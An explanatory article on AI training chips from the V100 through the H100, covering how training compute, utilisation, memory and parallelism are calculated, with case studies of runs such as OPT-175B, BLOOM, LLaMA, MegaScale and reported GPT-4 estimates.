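# AI training chips from the Nvidia A100 to the H100 and after, and how they shape what frontier labs can train

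## How training runs, chips and clusters are measured

AI training chips, generally called accelerators, are processors that do the arithmetic of neural networks. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, on clusters of thousands and sometimes hundreds of thousands of these chips. The most widely used accelerators come from Nvidia, an American company that started out making graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games. They include the A100 of 2020, the H100 of 2022, and the later Blackwell and Rubin generations. Google designs a rival chip called the TPU, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. How large a model a company can train, and how quickly, depends on how many chips it has, how fast each one is, and how much of that speed they keep when working together on one job.

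### Counting the arithmetic

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model has about ten thousand entries, and passes the vector through dozens of layers, each of which multiplies it by several matrices. The numbers in those matrices are the model's parameters, or weights, and training means adjusting them until the model predicts text well. The other steps in a layer add little computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph explain in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) that the work of the matrix multiplications grows with the square of the vector's length, while the work of most other steps grows only in proportion to the length.

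The computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does per second. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both, which is confusing. The speed of modern chips is usually given in TFLOP/s, or trillions of FLOP/s.

So how many FLOP does a training run take? How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook that came out of Google DeepMind, derives the answer from the matrices. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each token costs one multiplication and one addition per parameter: 2 FLOP. The backward pass then works out how each weight should change to reduce the error, and it takes two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One gives the correction (the gradient) for the layer's own weights.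 The other gives the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs for its corrections. That makes 4 FLOP more, and so:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

EleutherAI, a research group, traces the rule to the scaling-law papers of OpenAI and DeepMind, which also checked it by experiment.

The rule leaves out attention scoring, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the text, because the compute it needs grows with the length of the text. According to the chapter, attention scoring takes T/(8D) times as much compute as the rest of the model, where T is the number of tokens in the text and D is the length of the vector. If D is 8,000, attention scoring adds an eighth for a text of 8,000 tokens and equals the rest at about 64,000 tokens.

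The formula needs a different correction for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Only the parameters a token passes through should therefore be counted in the formula. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion of them per token, each training token takes about as much arithmetic as in an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

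### From FLOP to days

Dividing the total by the speed of the cluster gives the time:

days = total FLOP / (chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × MFU × 86,400)

The last number is the number of seconds in a day. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of the cluster's peak FLOP/s that goes into the model's own arithmetic.

Take GPT-3, the model OpenAI published in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which by the rule comes to a little over 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI used an older Nvidia chip, but suppose the run had taken place on 1,000 A100s, each with a peak of 312 TFLOP/s, at 40% MFU:

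3.1 × 10^23 / (1,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 86,400) ≈ 29 days

At 20% MFU, the same run takes 57 days. On the same number of H100s, each with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, it takes nine days at the original 40% MFU.

MFU is harder to determine than the chip count and the peak, which come from an invoice and a datasheet, because it depends on the model, the network and the skill of the engineers. Some performance is lost inside the chip. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, H100s and Blackwell B200s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their stated peak, while TPUs come closer to 95%. Chips also lose time waiting for data from other chips, and they repeat some of their arithmetic. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, and storing all of them would take about 84 terabytes for a batch of 4 million tokens in a 64-layer model with vectors of 8,192 entries.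 Engineers therefore store only some of the results and recompute the rest. This keeps the chips busy but doesn't count towards MFU, because 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out the repeated work. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, gave a range of 20 to 70% for training runs in *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). On the same chips, a run that takes one month at 70% would take more than three at 20%.

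### Which peak?

A chip has a different peak speed for each number format it supports. The format sets how many bits store each value. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster and reduces the data to be moved, but makes values less precise. FP32, the old standard, uses 32 bits. BF16 uses 16: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the range, and seven for the fraction, which sets the precision. It covers the same range as FP32 with much less precision.

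Eight bits can't provide both wide range and high precision, so FP8 comes in two layouts. One has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, with a maximum value of 448. The other has five exponent bits and two fraction bits, with a maximum of 57,344. *Resource Accounting for Transformer Models*, a set of technical notes, recommends the first for the forward pass, where precision matters more, and the second for gradients, where range matters more. FP4 has only sixteen bit patterns. The 4-bit formats that Nvidia added with Blackwell, MXFP4 and NVFP4, partly compensate by giving each small block of values a shared scaling factor.

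Halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a reference table for programmers, lists the H100 at 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 in FP8; the A100 doesn't support FP8. Comparing a new chip's FP4 speed with an old chip's FP16 speed therefore exaggerates progress, because part of the gain comes from the change of format. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, criticize "Huang's law", a popular measure of progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, for mixing formats in this way, which produces a growth rate nearly double the one they find.

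The peak speed on a datasheet can also be misleading. Since the A100, Nvidia's chips have been able to skip some multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Nvidia often prints the peak for this "sparse" case, which is exactly twice the "dense" peak for ordinary matrices. Ordinary training doesn't produce matrices with that pattern, so the dense figure is the one to use. The H100 datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s in BF16, with an asterisk, but the dense figure is 989. Confusingly, 1,979 is also the chip's dense peak in FP8. Using the A100's sparse peak in the GPT-3 example would halve the estimated training time to two weeks.

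### The three limits of a chip

*How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a GPU as essentially a set of matrix-multiplying cores next to a block of fast memory. The multiplying happens in tensor cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The first tensor cores multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third, doing 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle. Later ones take larger matrices. The memory beside the processor is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks.

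A chip is limited by how fast it calculates, how many bytes its memory holds, and how many bytes per second it can move between memory and cores. Memory size determines whether a model fits on one chip. GPT-3's weights alone take 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, several times what one A100 holds, and training also needs room for gradients and other data. A large model therefore has to be spread across many chips even when training speed doesn't matter.

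The third limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data between its memory and its cores. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second and can do about 295 FLOP in BF16 in the time it takes to read one byte. This ratio is the chip's arithmetic intensity. A calculation also has an arithmetic intensity, which is the number of FLOP it involves for each byte it moves. If that is lower than the chip's, the cores have to wait for data. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* gives a program's maximum speed as the lower of the chip's peak FLOP/s and the program's arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth.

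Matrix multiplication does well by this measure because it can use each weight many times. Suppose a chip multiplies the vectors of B tokens by one matrix. It does 2B FLOP for every weight, and in BF16 each weight is two bytes. If the matrix is much bigger than the batch of tokens, most of the memory traffic comes from reading weights, so the intensity is about B FLOP per byte. An H100 needs around 300 tokens at a time to reach its peak speed, and with 100 it reaches about a third of that. Switching to FP8 barely changes the threshold, since it doubles the arithmetic speed and halves the bytes per weight.

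A training batch contains millions of tokens, far more than 300, but a cluster splits both the batch and the matrices into pieces for thousands of chips, and smaller pieces have lower intensity. Newer chips also need higher intensity to stay busy; the A100 needs only about 156 FLOP per byte. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed in Nvidia's datacenter GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

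### Joining chips together

The scale-up domain is the group of chips joined by the fastest links, which Nvidia calls NVLink. In an H100 server, the domain has eight GPUs, each with 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth. Nvidia extended it to 72 GPUs in its Blackwell racks, at 1,800 gigabytes per second each. The scale-out network, InfiniBand or Ethernet, connects servers or racks through layers of switches and can grow to many thousands of GPUs, but it is much slower. In the H100 generation, traffic to the network first crosses a PCIe connection, which Epoch AI says has a seventh of NVLink's bandwidth.

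Engineers divide a training run among chips according to which links the traffic will use. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count four ways to divide a run, and argue that these are the only ones possible for a model made of matrix multiplications.

Data parallelism splits each batch of training examples among groups of chips, each holding a full copy of the model. Each group computes gradients from its own share of the batch. Once per training step, the groups add their gradients together so that every copy makes the same update. In this exchange, each copy receives about two numbers for every parameter, which comes to 700 gigabytes a step for a model of GPT-3's size with two-byte gradients.

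Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. Each chip holds a slice of every matrix and computes part of the result. The chips then exchange activations, the vectors of the tokens being processed, to combine their parts. They do this in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, and the calculation can't continue until they finish. Tensor parallelism therefore depends more heavily on fast links than any other method.

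Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a run of consecutive layers. A token's vector crosses the network only where one stage hands over to the next, so there is little to send. The trouble is waiting. If a whole batch went through eight stages in one piece, seven of the eight would be idle at any moment. Engineers instead feed the batch in as small pieces called microbatches, one behind another, and the idle share falls to

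(stages − 1) / (stages − 1 + microbatches)

With eight pipeline stages and eight microbatches, the chips are still idle 47% of the time. With 64 microbatches this falls to 10%, but each microbatch is smaller and the chips must read the weights again for every one, which lowers the arithmetic intensity. Another way to reduce idle time is to give each stage several separate runs of layers, so that a microbatch passes through it more than once and the initial wait is shorter. A schedule from Qi and colleagues in 2024 removes the idle time in principle. No other stage needs the gradients for a stage's own weights, so the chips can postpone computing them until they would otherwise be idle.

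Expert parallelism, which applies only to mixture-of-experts models, places different experts on different chips. In each mixture-of-experts layer, the chips send every token's vector to the chips that hold its experts, then send the results back, and the backward pass repeats the exchange. Some chips also get more work than others if the router sends more tokens to some experts.

Large runs combine these methods. *LLM training*, a practitioner's reference page, describes a typical layout for eight-GPU servers that uses tensor parallelism within each server over NVLink, pipeline parallelism across 16 servers, and data parallelism over the rest. One copy of the model then occupies 128 GPUs, and a thousand servers hold about 62 copies. A larger scale-up domain of 72 chips allows more flexible layouts, because tensor and expert parallelism can spread across all 72 without using the slow network.

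### Adding up different chips

Companies own mixtures of chips, so the number of chips is a poor measure of their computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit performance by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The conversion matters most when a company is changing generations. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That was about 65% more than in the second quarter, but their computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

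A figure in H100-equivalents replaces chips × peak FLOP/s in the time formula. It doesn't indicate MFU, because it ignores memory and links. Nvidia's H200, for example, counts as exactly one H100 because it has the same processor, although it has more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth.

In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Measured by peak 8-bit performance, the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Measured by the new index, its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The index measures inference, the running of finished models, where a chip produces text one token at a time and has to read many weights for little arithmetic. Training reuses each weight far more, so H100-equivalents are probably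 less misleading there, though they will still undervalue a chip whose main improvement is in its memory or its links to other chips.

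## The A100 years, 2020 to 2022

### From the V100 to the A100

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the V100, the 2017 chip in which Nvidia introduced tensor cores. A V100 has 640 of them, each doing 128 FLOP per clock cycle. PC Gamer's *Nvidia reveals Volta GV100 GPU and the Tesla V100* derives the chip's peak from these numbers and a clock speed of 1,455 MHz:

640 × 128 × 1.455 × 10^9 ≈ 119 × 10^12 FLOP/s

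*NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018) lists a twelvefold gain in training speed for the V100 over Nvidia's previous chip, the P100. That figure compares the V100's 16-bit speed with the P100's 32-bit speed. With both chips at 16 bits, the gain was about sixfold. Memory bandwidth rose by only a quarter, to 900 gigabytes per second, so arithmetic intensity at 16 bits rose from about 30 FLOP per byte on the P100 to more than 130 on the V100.

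The A100 followed in 2020 with a dense 16-bit peak of 312 TFLOP/s, about two and a half times the V100's and a third of the H100's. ALCF (2021), a supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, compared the A100 with the V100. The number of processing blocks rose only from 80 to 108, so most of the gain came from tensor cores that do more work per cycle. NVLink bandwidth doubled to 600 GB/s, and memory bandwidth rose to 1,555 GB/s. The cache, a small store close to the cores, grew from 6 to 40 MB, which lets the cores reuse more data without fetching it again from HBM. The first A100s had 40 GB of HBM, and Nvidia soon added a version with 80 GB. In Nvidia's standard server, NVLink switches connected each of the eight A100s to all the others.

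The A100 also added BF16. The V100's tensor cores accepted only FP16, which has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. FP16 can't store values above 65,504, and it rounds very small gradients to zero. To keep those gradients, engineers use loss scaling, which multiplies the model's error by a large factor before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same factor afterwards. If a gradient overflows, the software skips that step and lowers the factor. BF16 has the range of FP32, so it doesn't need loss scaling, and according to Nvidia the A100 runs it as fast as FP16.

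### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Training takes about eight times as much memory as a model's 16-bit weights alone. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted the bytes for each parameter with Adam, a popular optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates):

- 2 bytes for the weight in 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a second copy of the weight in 32 bits
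- 4 bytes for a running average of the gradient
- 4 bytes for a running average of the gradient's square

Adam uses the two averages to set the size of each update. It also needs the 32-bit copy, because a single update is often too small to change a 16-bit weight. These last three items make up the optimiser state. Researchers still use this count; *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) adopts it as a convention. For a model of GPT-3's size it gives:

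175 × 10^9 parameters × 16 bytes = 2.8 TB

2.8 TB / 80 GB = 35 A100s

With 40 GB A100s, the number is 70. A server with eight 80 GB chips has room for 40 billion parameters at most.

These are minimums, because the chips must also store activations. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, which take 3 GB as 16-bit weights and 24 GB in training. Rajbhandari and colleagues put its activations at another 60 GB for a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens, or 8 GB if the chips recompute most of them. On V100s with 32 GB, ordinary data parallelism ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters, although 2 billion would fit at 16 bytes per parameter if nothing else needed memory.

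With ordinary data parallelism, adding chips doesn't reduce the memory each one needs, because every copy of the model keeps all 16 bytes per parameter. Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed ZeRO, which divides those bytes among the chips. Dividing only the optimiser state cuts memory per chip by up to a factor of four, and dividing the gradients as well cuts it by up to eight. If the weights are also divided, memory per chip falls in proportion to the number of chips, and a trillion-parameter model needs 16 GB on each of 1,024 GPUs. Dividing the weights increases communication by 50%, because the chips have to fetch each layer's weights from one another before using them.

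A server can also keep the model in its ordinary memory and pass it through the GPU layer by layer. *MegaTrain* (2026) describes a system that does this and trains models of more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU. Memory alone therefore doesn't make a large cluster necessary, but training time does, because one A100 at 40% MFU would need about 80 years to train GPT-3.

### Megatron-LM and the eight-chip server

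The first version of Megatron-LM, Nvidia's software for splitting large models across GPUs, used tensor parallelism. *Megatron-LM* (2019) reports training a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs. The software performed poorly once a single copy of the model no longer fit in one server. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used it to split a 40-billion-parameter model across two V100 servers, each GPU ran at about 5 TFLOP/s, less than 5% of its peak.

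Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues kept tensor parallelism inside each eight-GPU server, where NVLink connects the GPUs, and used pipeline and data parallelism between servers (*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, 2021).

The tensor split divides the matrices in each layer among GPUs. Part of each layer multiplies the token vectors by one matrix, applies a simple function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Megatron-LM splits the first matrix by columns and the second by rows. Each GPU can then compute with its pieces of both matrices without communicating with the others, and the GPUs add up their results only at the end. The attention part of the layer splits in a similar way, so each layer needs two of these sums in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

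This is still a lot of traffic. A model of GPT-3's size might have every layer split over eight GPUs and its 96 layers divided into eight pipeline stages. Each GPU then has to send about 4.2 GB for every 2,048-token text, according to the formula from Narayanan and colleagues. NVLink on the A100 carries 300 GB per second in each direction, so this takes at least 14 milliseconds. The arithmetic for the same text takes at least 110 milliseconds, so the delay is tolerable. The InfiniBand cards in Nvidia's cluster carried 25 GB per second each. The exchange would take about 170 milliseconds over those cards, longer than the arithmetic.

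A pipeline stage sends only about 50 megabytes per text in each pass, which InfiniBand can handle. Narayanan and colleagues reduced this traffic further by removing duplicates. All eight GPUs in a server hold the same vectors at the end of a stage, so each GPU sends one eighth of them through its own network card, and the GPUs in the next server reassemble the pieces over NVLink. This raised throughput by up to 11%. How the model was split across GPUs mattered much more. In tests on 64 A100s, training was fastest when tensor parallelism covered exactly the eight GPUs of a server, and poor combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the speed.

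Data parallelism then copies the whole arrangement, and the batch size limits the number of copies. GPT-3's batches had 1,536 texts, so at most 1,536 copies of the model could have split a batch between them.

In their largest test, Narayanan and colleagues ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s. They used six copies of the model, each split across 512 GPUs in 64 pipeline stages of eight GPUs. The GPUs averaged 163 TFLOP/s each, or 52% of peak. That figure includes recomputation, which raises the computation from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Without recomputation, the MFU is about 39%.

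This was a speed test, and Nvidia didn't train the model to the end. Narayanan and colleagues estimated that a full run on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days, and that GPT-3 would take 34 days on 1,024 A100s. The model's checkpoint, the saved state from which training can resume, took up 13.8 terabytes, or about 14 bytes per parameter. This is consistent with the memory count of 16 bytes per parameter, because a checkpoint doesn't need the 2 bytes used for gradients.

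Nvidia and Microsoft used the same layout to train a real model with 530 billion parameters. Each copy of the model ran on 280 A100s, split into 35 pipeline stages of eight chips each.

### OPT-175B, BLOOM and LLaMA

Meta trained OPT-175B, an open model built to match GPT-3, between 5 November 2021 and 6 January 2022. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that training ran on 992 A100s with 80 GB each, at up to 147 TFLOP/s per GPU. Meta combined Megatron-LM's tensor parallelism with Fully Sharded Data Parallel, which divides the model's state among chips as ZeRO does. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says this was roughly 17% faster than Nvidia's researchers had published for similar hardware, but Narayanan and colleagues had already measured 141 to 153 TFLOP/s for a model this size.

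The run took much longer than that speed implies. *OPT-175B*, a reference page that draws on the 114-page logbook Meta released, gives a total of 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which appears to include recomputation. At 147 TFLOP/s per GPU, that is about 34 days of work. The run lasted 63 calendar days, or 56 by another account, so the page puts the cluster's uptime at 52 to 59%. The true uptime may be higher, since 147 was the best speed and the average was probably lower. Excluding recomputation, training used only about a fifth of the cluster's peak throughput over those two months.

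Hardware failures caused much of the lost time. The run used 124 servers at once, and over the two months Meta's engineers swapped out more than 100. The failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, in which the engineers paused training, tested the servers, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues estimate that there were another 70 or more automatic restarts.

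The training was also unstable. Several times the loss, which measures the model's prediction error, rose sharply instead of falling. Zhang and colleagues had kept the weights in FP16, although the A100 supports BF16, and they noticed that these spikes tended to coincide with the loss-scaling factor collapsing to zero. They responded by returning to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with smaller weight updates.

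The team behind BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, avoided most of this by using BF16. An open collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, from March to July 2022. According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the team had earlier spent several months on a 104-billion-parameter model in FP16, which failed completely because the loss kept diverging. With BF16, BLOOM's training went fairly smoothly. The two runs weren't a controlled comparison, but Meta's experience and the advice the team got from the engineers of the 530-billion-parameter model also suggest that BF16 helped.

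BLOOM trained on 384 A100s, with 32 more as spares, for 117 days according to InfoQ (2022). For 350 billion training tokens, the time formula gives an average MFU of about 31%, including interruptions. BLOOM's average was well above OPT's, on a cluster two-fifths the size. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two GPU failures a week. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure every three to six hours.

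Meta's next models, described in *LLaMA* (2023), were smaller, with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta trained the largest on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 2,048 A100s that each processed about 380 tokens per second. At that rate, training would take 21 days without failures, with an MFU of nearly 48%. The run used about 1.7 times as much computation as OPT-175B's, although the model had little more than a third as many parameters.

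Meta chose smaller models so that they would be cheap to run after training, but their size also eased the memory problem. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 65-billion-parameter model needs 13 A100s to hold its weights, gradients and optimiser state, compared with 35 for GPT-3. The 13-billion-parameter version did better than GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and all of this data fits easily in a single eight-chip server.

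### Beyond 4,000 GPUs

Failures become routine on larger clusters. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) notes that a day on 4,096 A100s, the cluster used for Falcon-180B, equals more than 11 years of use of a single chip. Falcon's engineers traced a large majority of their hardware failures to A100s with corrupted rows of memory. Often these chips reported no error, and the only sign was a calculation that returned something other than a number. To find the bad chips, the engineers ran a series of large matrix multiplications at every startup.

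ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, used more than 10,000 GPUs. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes them only as "NVIDIA Ampere" GPUs, the A100's generation. Most of the paper's speed and MFU figures imply a peak of 312 TFLOP/s per chip, which matches both the A100 and the A800, a version with slower NVLink that Nvidia made for China. We therefore can't tell from these figures which of the two ByteDance used.

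Jiang and colleagues at ByteDance built MegaScale by extending Megatron-LM. In a benchmark with a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs, MegaScale reached 55.2% MFU, compared with 41.2% for the version of Megatron-LM they started from. At MegaScale's speed, training the model on 300 billion tokens would take 1.75 days. On 3,072 GPUs, MegaScale reached 59.1% MFU. Both tests used the same batch size, so each GPU in the larger cluster had less work to do between data exchanges.

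Jiang and colleagues broke down this improvement in a smaller test on 256 GPUs, where MFU rose from 47.7% to 65.3%. About a third of the gain came from sending data while the chips were calculating, and nearly half came from changes to the model or the training method. These included running the two parts of each layer at the same time, limiting attention to nearby tokens, and tripling the batch size with a different optimiser. They found no loss of quality from these changes in tests on a 13-billion-parameter model, but a lab that wanted to keep the standard design couldn't expect the full 55.2%.

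ByteDance also used MegaScale in a production run to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on trillions of tokens. The run lasted several weeks on more than 10,000 GPUs and restarted over 100 times. The software handled more than 90% of the faults without human help. On average, it took less than 10 minutes to find a fault and run its tests, then up to 15 minutes to recover the lost progress. A hundred restarts at 25 minutes each total about 42 hours, which is consistent with the company's figure of over 90% effective training time. The OPT-175B run restarted about as many times on a tenth as many GPUs, and lost a much larger share of its time.

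Machines that weren't broken could still slow training, because all the GPUs wait for one another at each step and a single slow server holds up the entire cluster. Jiang and colleagues found that about 0.5% of machines were substantially slower than the rest. Some took around 10% longer to do the same calculations, and removing these raised MFU by about 0.7 percentage points.

### GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it didn't disclose the hardware or the amount of computation behind it. The widely repeated figure of 25,000 A100s comes from outsiders. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, published a detailed account for subscribers to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, which they based on "many sources" that they didn't name. They described GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model with more than a trillion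 parameters in total. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of figures that circulated online, gives about 25,000 A100s, 90 to 100 days, an MFU of 32 to 36% and a total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. With the middle of each range, the time formula gives:

25,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 95 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The figures are consistent with each other, but that doesn't confirm them, because anyone who had guessed three of them could have calculated the fourth. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) also uses 90 to 100 days, taken from Epoch AI's database of models, but that estimate may well come from the same reports.

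GPU memory provides a separate check on the reported layout. According to the repost, each copy of GPT-4 used eight-way tensor parallelism and 15 pipeline stages, so it ran on 120 GPUs with at most 9.6 TB of memory in total. A trillion parameters at 16 bytes each would need 16 TB. The layout would fit if the copies divided the optimiser state among themselves, as in the first stage of ZeRO. Each GPU would then hold about 33 GB of weights and gradients for every trillion parameters, plus a small share of the optimiser state. The repost lists this step as likely, so the reported layout is at least feasible.

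The chip count is harder to pin down, because fewer chips could have done the same work in more time. Some outside estimates are 10,000 A100s, which would have needed about 200 days at 40% MFU. The repost calls GPT-4's utilisation "extremely low" and attributes this partly to the number of failures that forced restarts from checkpoints. It wasn't low by the standards of the time. BLOOM averaged about 31% on 384 GPUs, and OPT-175B did worse on 992.

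If the total is right, GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3 and more than eight times as much as PaLM, which Google trained on TPUs in 2022. According to the repost, by 2023 about 8,192 H100s could have done the same training in 55 days. That would require an MFU of 56% in BF16, slightly more than ByteDance's benchmark reached, but only 28% in FP8.

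## The H100 of 2022: where its speed came from

Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022, the same month the BLOOM team began training on A100s. Nvidia (2022) put its computing power at about six times the A100's, but that figure compares FP8 on the H100 with 16-bit arithmetic on the A100. When both chips use BF16, the H100 is 3.2 times as fast, and a lab gets a larger speedup only if its model trains well in FP8.

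### The factors behind "6x"

The same multiplication as for the V100 (tensor cores × FLOP per cycle × clock speed) gives the peaks of the two chips:

A100: 432 × 512 × 1.41 × 10^9 ≈ 312 × 10^12 FLOP/s

H100: 528 × 1,024 × 1.83 × 10^9 ≈ 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s

Both chips have four tensor cores in each processing block. The H100 has 132 blocks and the A100 has 108, a factor of 1.22. The H100's tensor cores do twice as much per cycle, and its clock is 1.3 times as fast:

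1.22 × 2 × 1.3 ≈ 3.2

FP8 doubles this to 6.3.

Some of the gain came from better manufacturing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fit 80 billion transistors on the H100, compared with 54 billion on the A100, in a slightly smaller area. According to Nvidia, the new process made possible the extra blocks and the higher clock speed. Those two changes alone would have made the chip only 1.6 times as fast. The redesigned tensor cores doubled that.

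The announcement gave preliminary figures of 1,000 TFLOP/s in BF16, 2,000 TFLOP/s in FP8, and 3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia now lists the shipped chip at 989 TFLOP/s in BF16, 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8, and 3.35 terabytes per second. These figures are for the SXM version, which goes into eight-GPU servers. A slower version on a PCIe card has 114 blocks and half the power limit.

### What grew less

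| | A100 (80 GB) | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak, dense | 312 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 3.2 |
| InfiniBand, per card and direction | 25 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 2.0 |
| Power limit | 400 W | 700 W | 1.75 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 1.7 |
| NVLink bandwidth | 600 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.5 |
| Cache | 40 MB | 50 MB | 1.25 |
| Memory size | 80 GB | 80 GB | 1.0 |

Nvidia's announcement made the H100's memory gains look larger by comparing it with the 40 GB A100. *H100 white paper*, a web page comparing the chips, lists the 80 GB A100's bandwidth as 2 TB/s. The H100 also uses more power, so it does only 1.8 times as much BF16 arithmetic per watt as the A100.

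The H100's arithmetic intensity in BF16 is 295 FLOP per byte, up from 156 on the A100. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes 2n³ FLOP and moves at least 6n² bytes, two for each number in the inputs and the result. That is at most n/3 FLOP per byte, so n must be at least about 470 for an A100 to run at full speed and about 885 for an H100. The matrices of a model like GPT-3 are larger than this even after an eight-way split, so the big multiplications can still run at full speed.

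Other parts of the model gain less. Normalisation, for example, rescales each token's vector and does only a few FLOP per byte, so it runs only about 1.7 times as fast. If such steps take 15% of the training time on an A100, the whole calculation would run 2.8 times as fast on an H100, and these steps would take 25% of the time.

Communication between chips is a similar problem because it sped up less than arithmetic did. When eight A100s share the layers of a GPT-3-sized model, each text needs about 14 milliseconds of NVLink traffic and 110 milliseconds of arithmetic. On H100s, the traffic takes about 9 milliseconds and the arithmetic 35. Traffic rises from 13% of the arithmetic time to 27%, so software has to do more of it while the chips are calculating.

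### Keeping the tensor cores busy

On its way to the tensor cores, data moves from HBM through a cache that all the processing blocks use, then into shared memory, a 228 KB store inside each block. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) gives the bandwidth of HBM, the cache and shared memory as 3.35, 12 and 31 terabytes per second, respectively.

To reduce traffic, software divides the result of a matrix multiplication into tiles and gives each block one tile at a time. A bigger tile reuses each number more often. For a tile of 128 × 128, the block needs 256 new numbers for every 32,768 FLOP, which is 64 FLOP per byte in BF16. That isn't enough, because the H100 can do 82 FLOP in the time its cache delivers one byte. A tile of 128 × 256 gives 85 FLOP per byte, which is just enough.

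The tiles also have to arrive on time. A GPU program runs as thousands of threads, which follow the same instructions on different data. The A100 could copy data in the background, but each thread had to work out the addresses for its own part of the tile and request it. These extra instructions took up time that the threads could have used for calculation.

The H100 has a separate unit for copying matrix tiles into shared memory, the Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA). Before the calculation starts, the software writes a short description of the matrix's location, dimensions and tile shape. A single thread can then request a tile by its coordinates, and the TMA works out the addresses and copies the data. Programmers use this to divide the threads into producers, which request tiles, and consumers, which start the multiplications. Shared memory holds two or more buffers, so the TMA can fill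 one while the consumers work on the tile in another. A counter tracks how many bytes have arrived, and the consumers wait until the tile is complete.

Several blocks often need the same tile. The H100 can group up to 16 blocks into a cluster, and the TMA can read a tile from the cache once and deliver it to all of them.

*When and Why to Use TMA* (Bose, Avalos Baddouh and colleagues, 2026) reports that each TMA request has an overhead of about 170 clock cycles, which is worthwhile for a large tile but not for a small piece of data. Expert programmers still use the A100's method for some transfers, especially when a trained model has to read data scattered around memory. The matrix multiplications in training mostly move large, regular tiles, which suit the TMA well.

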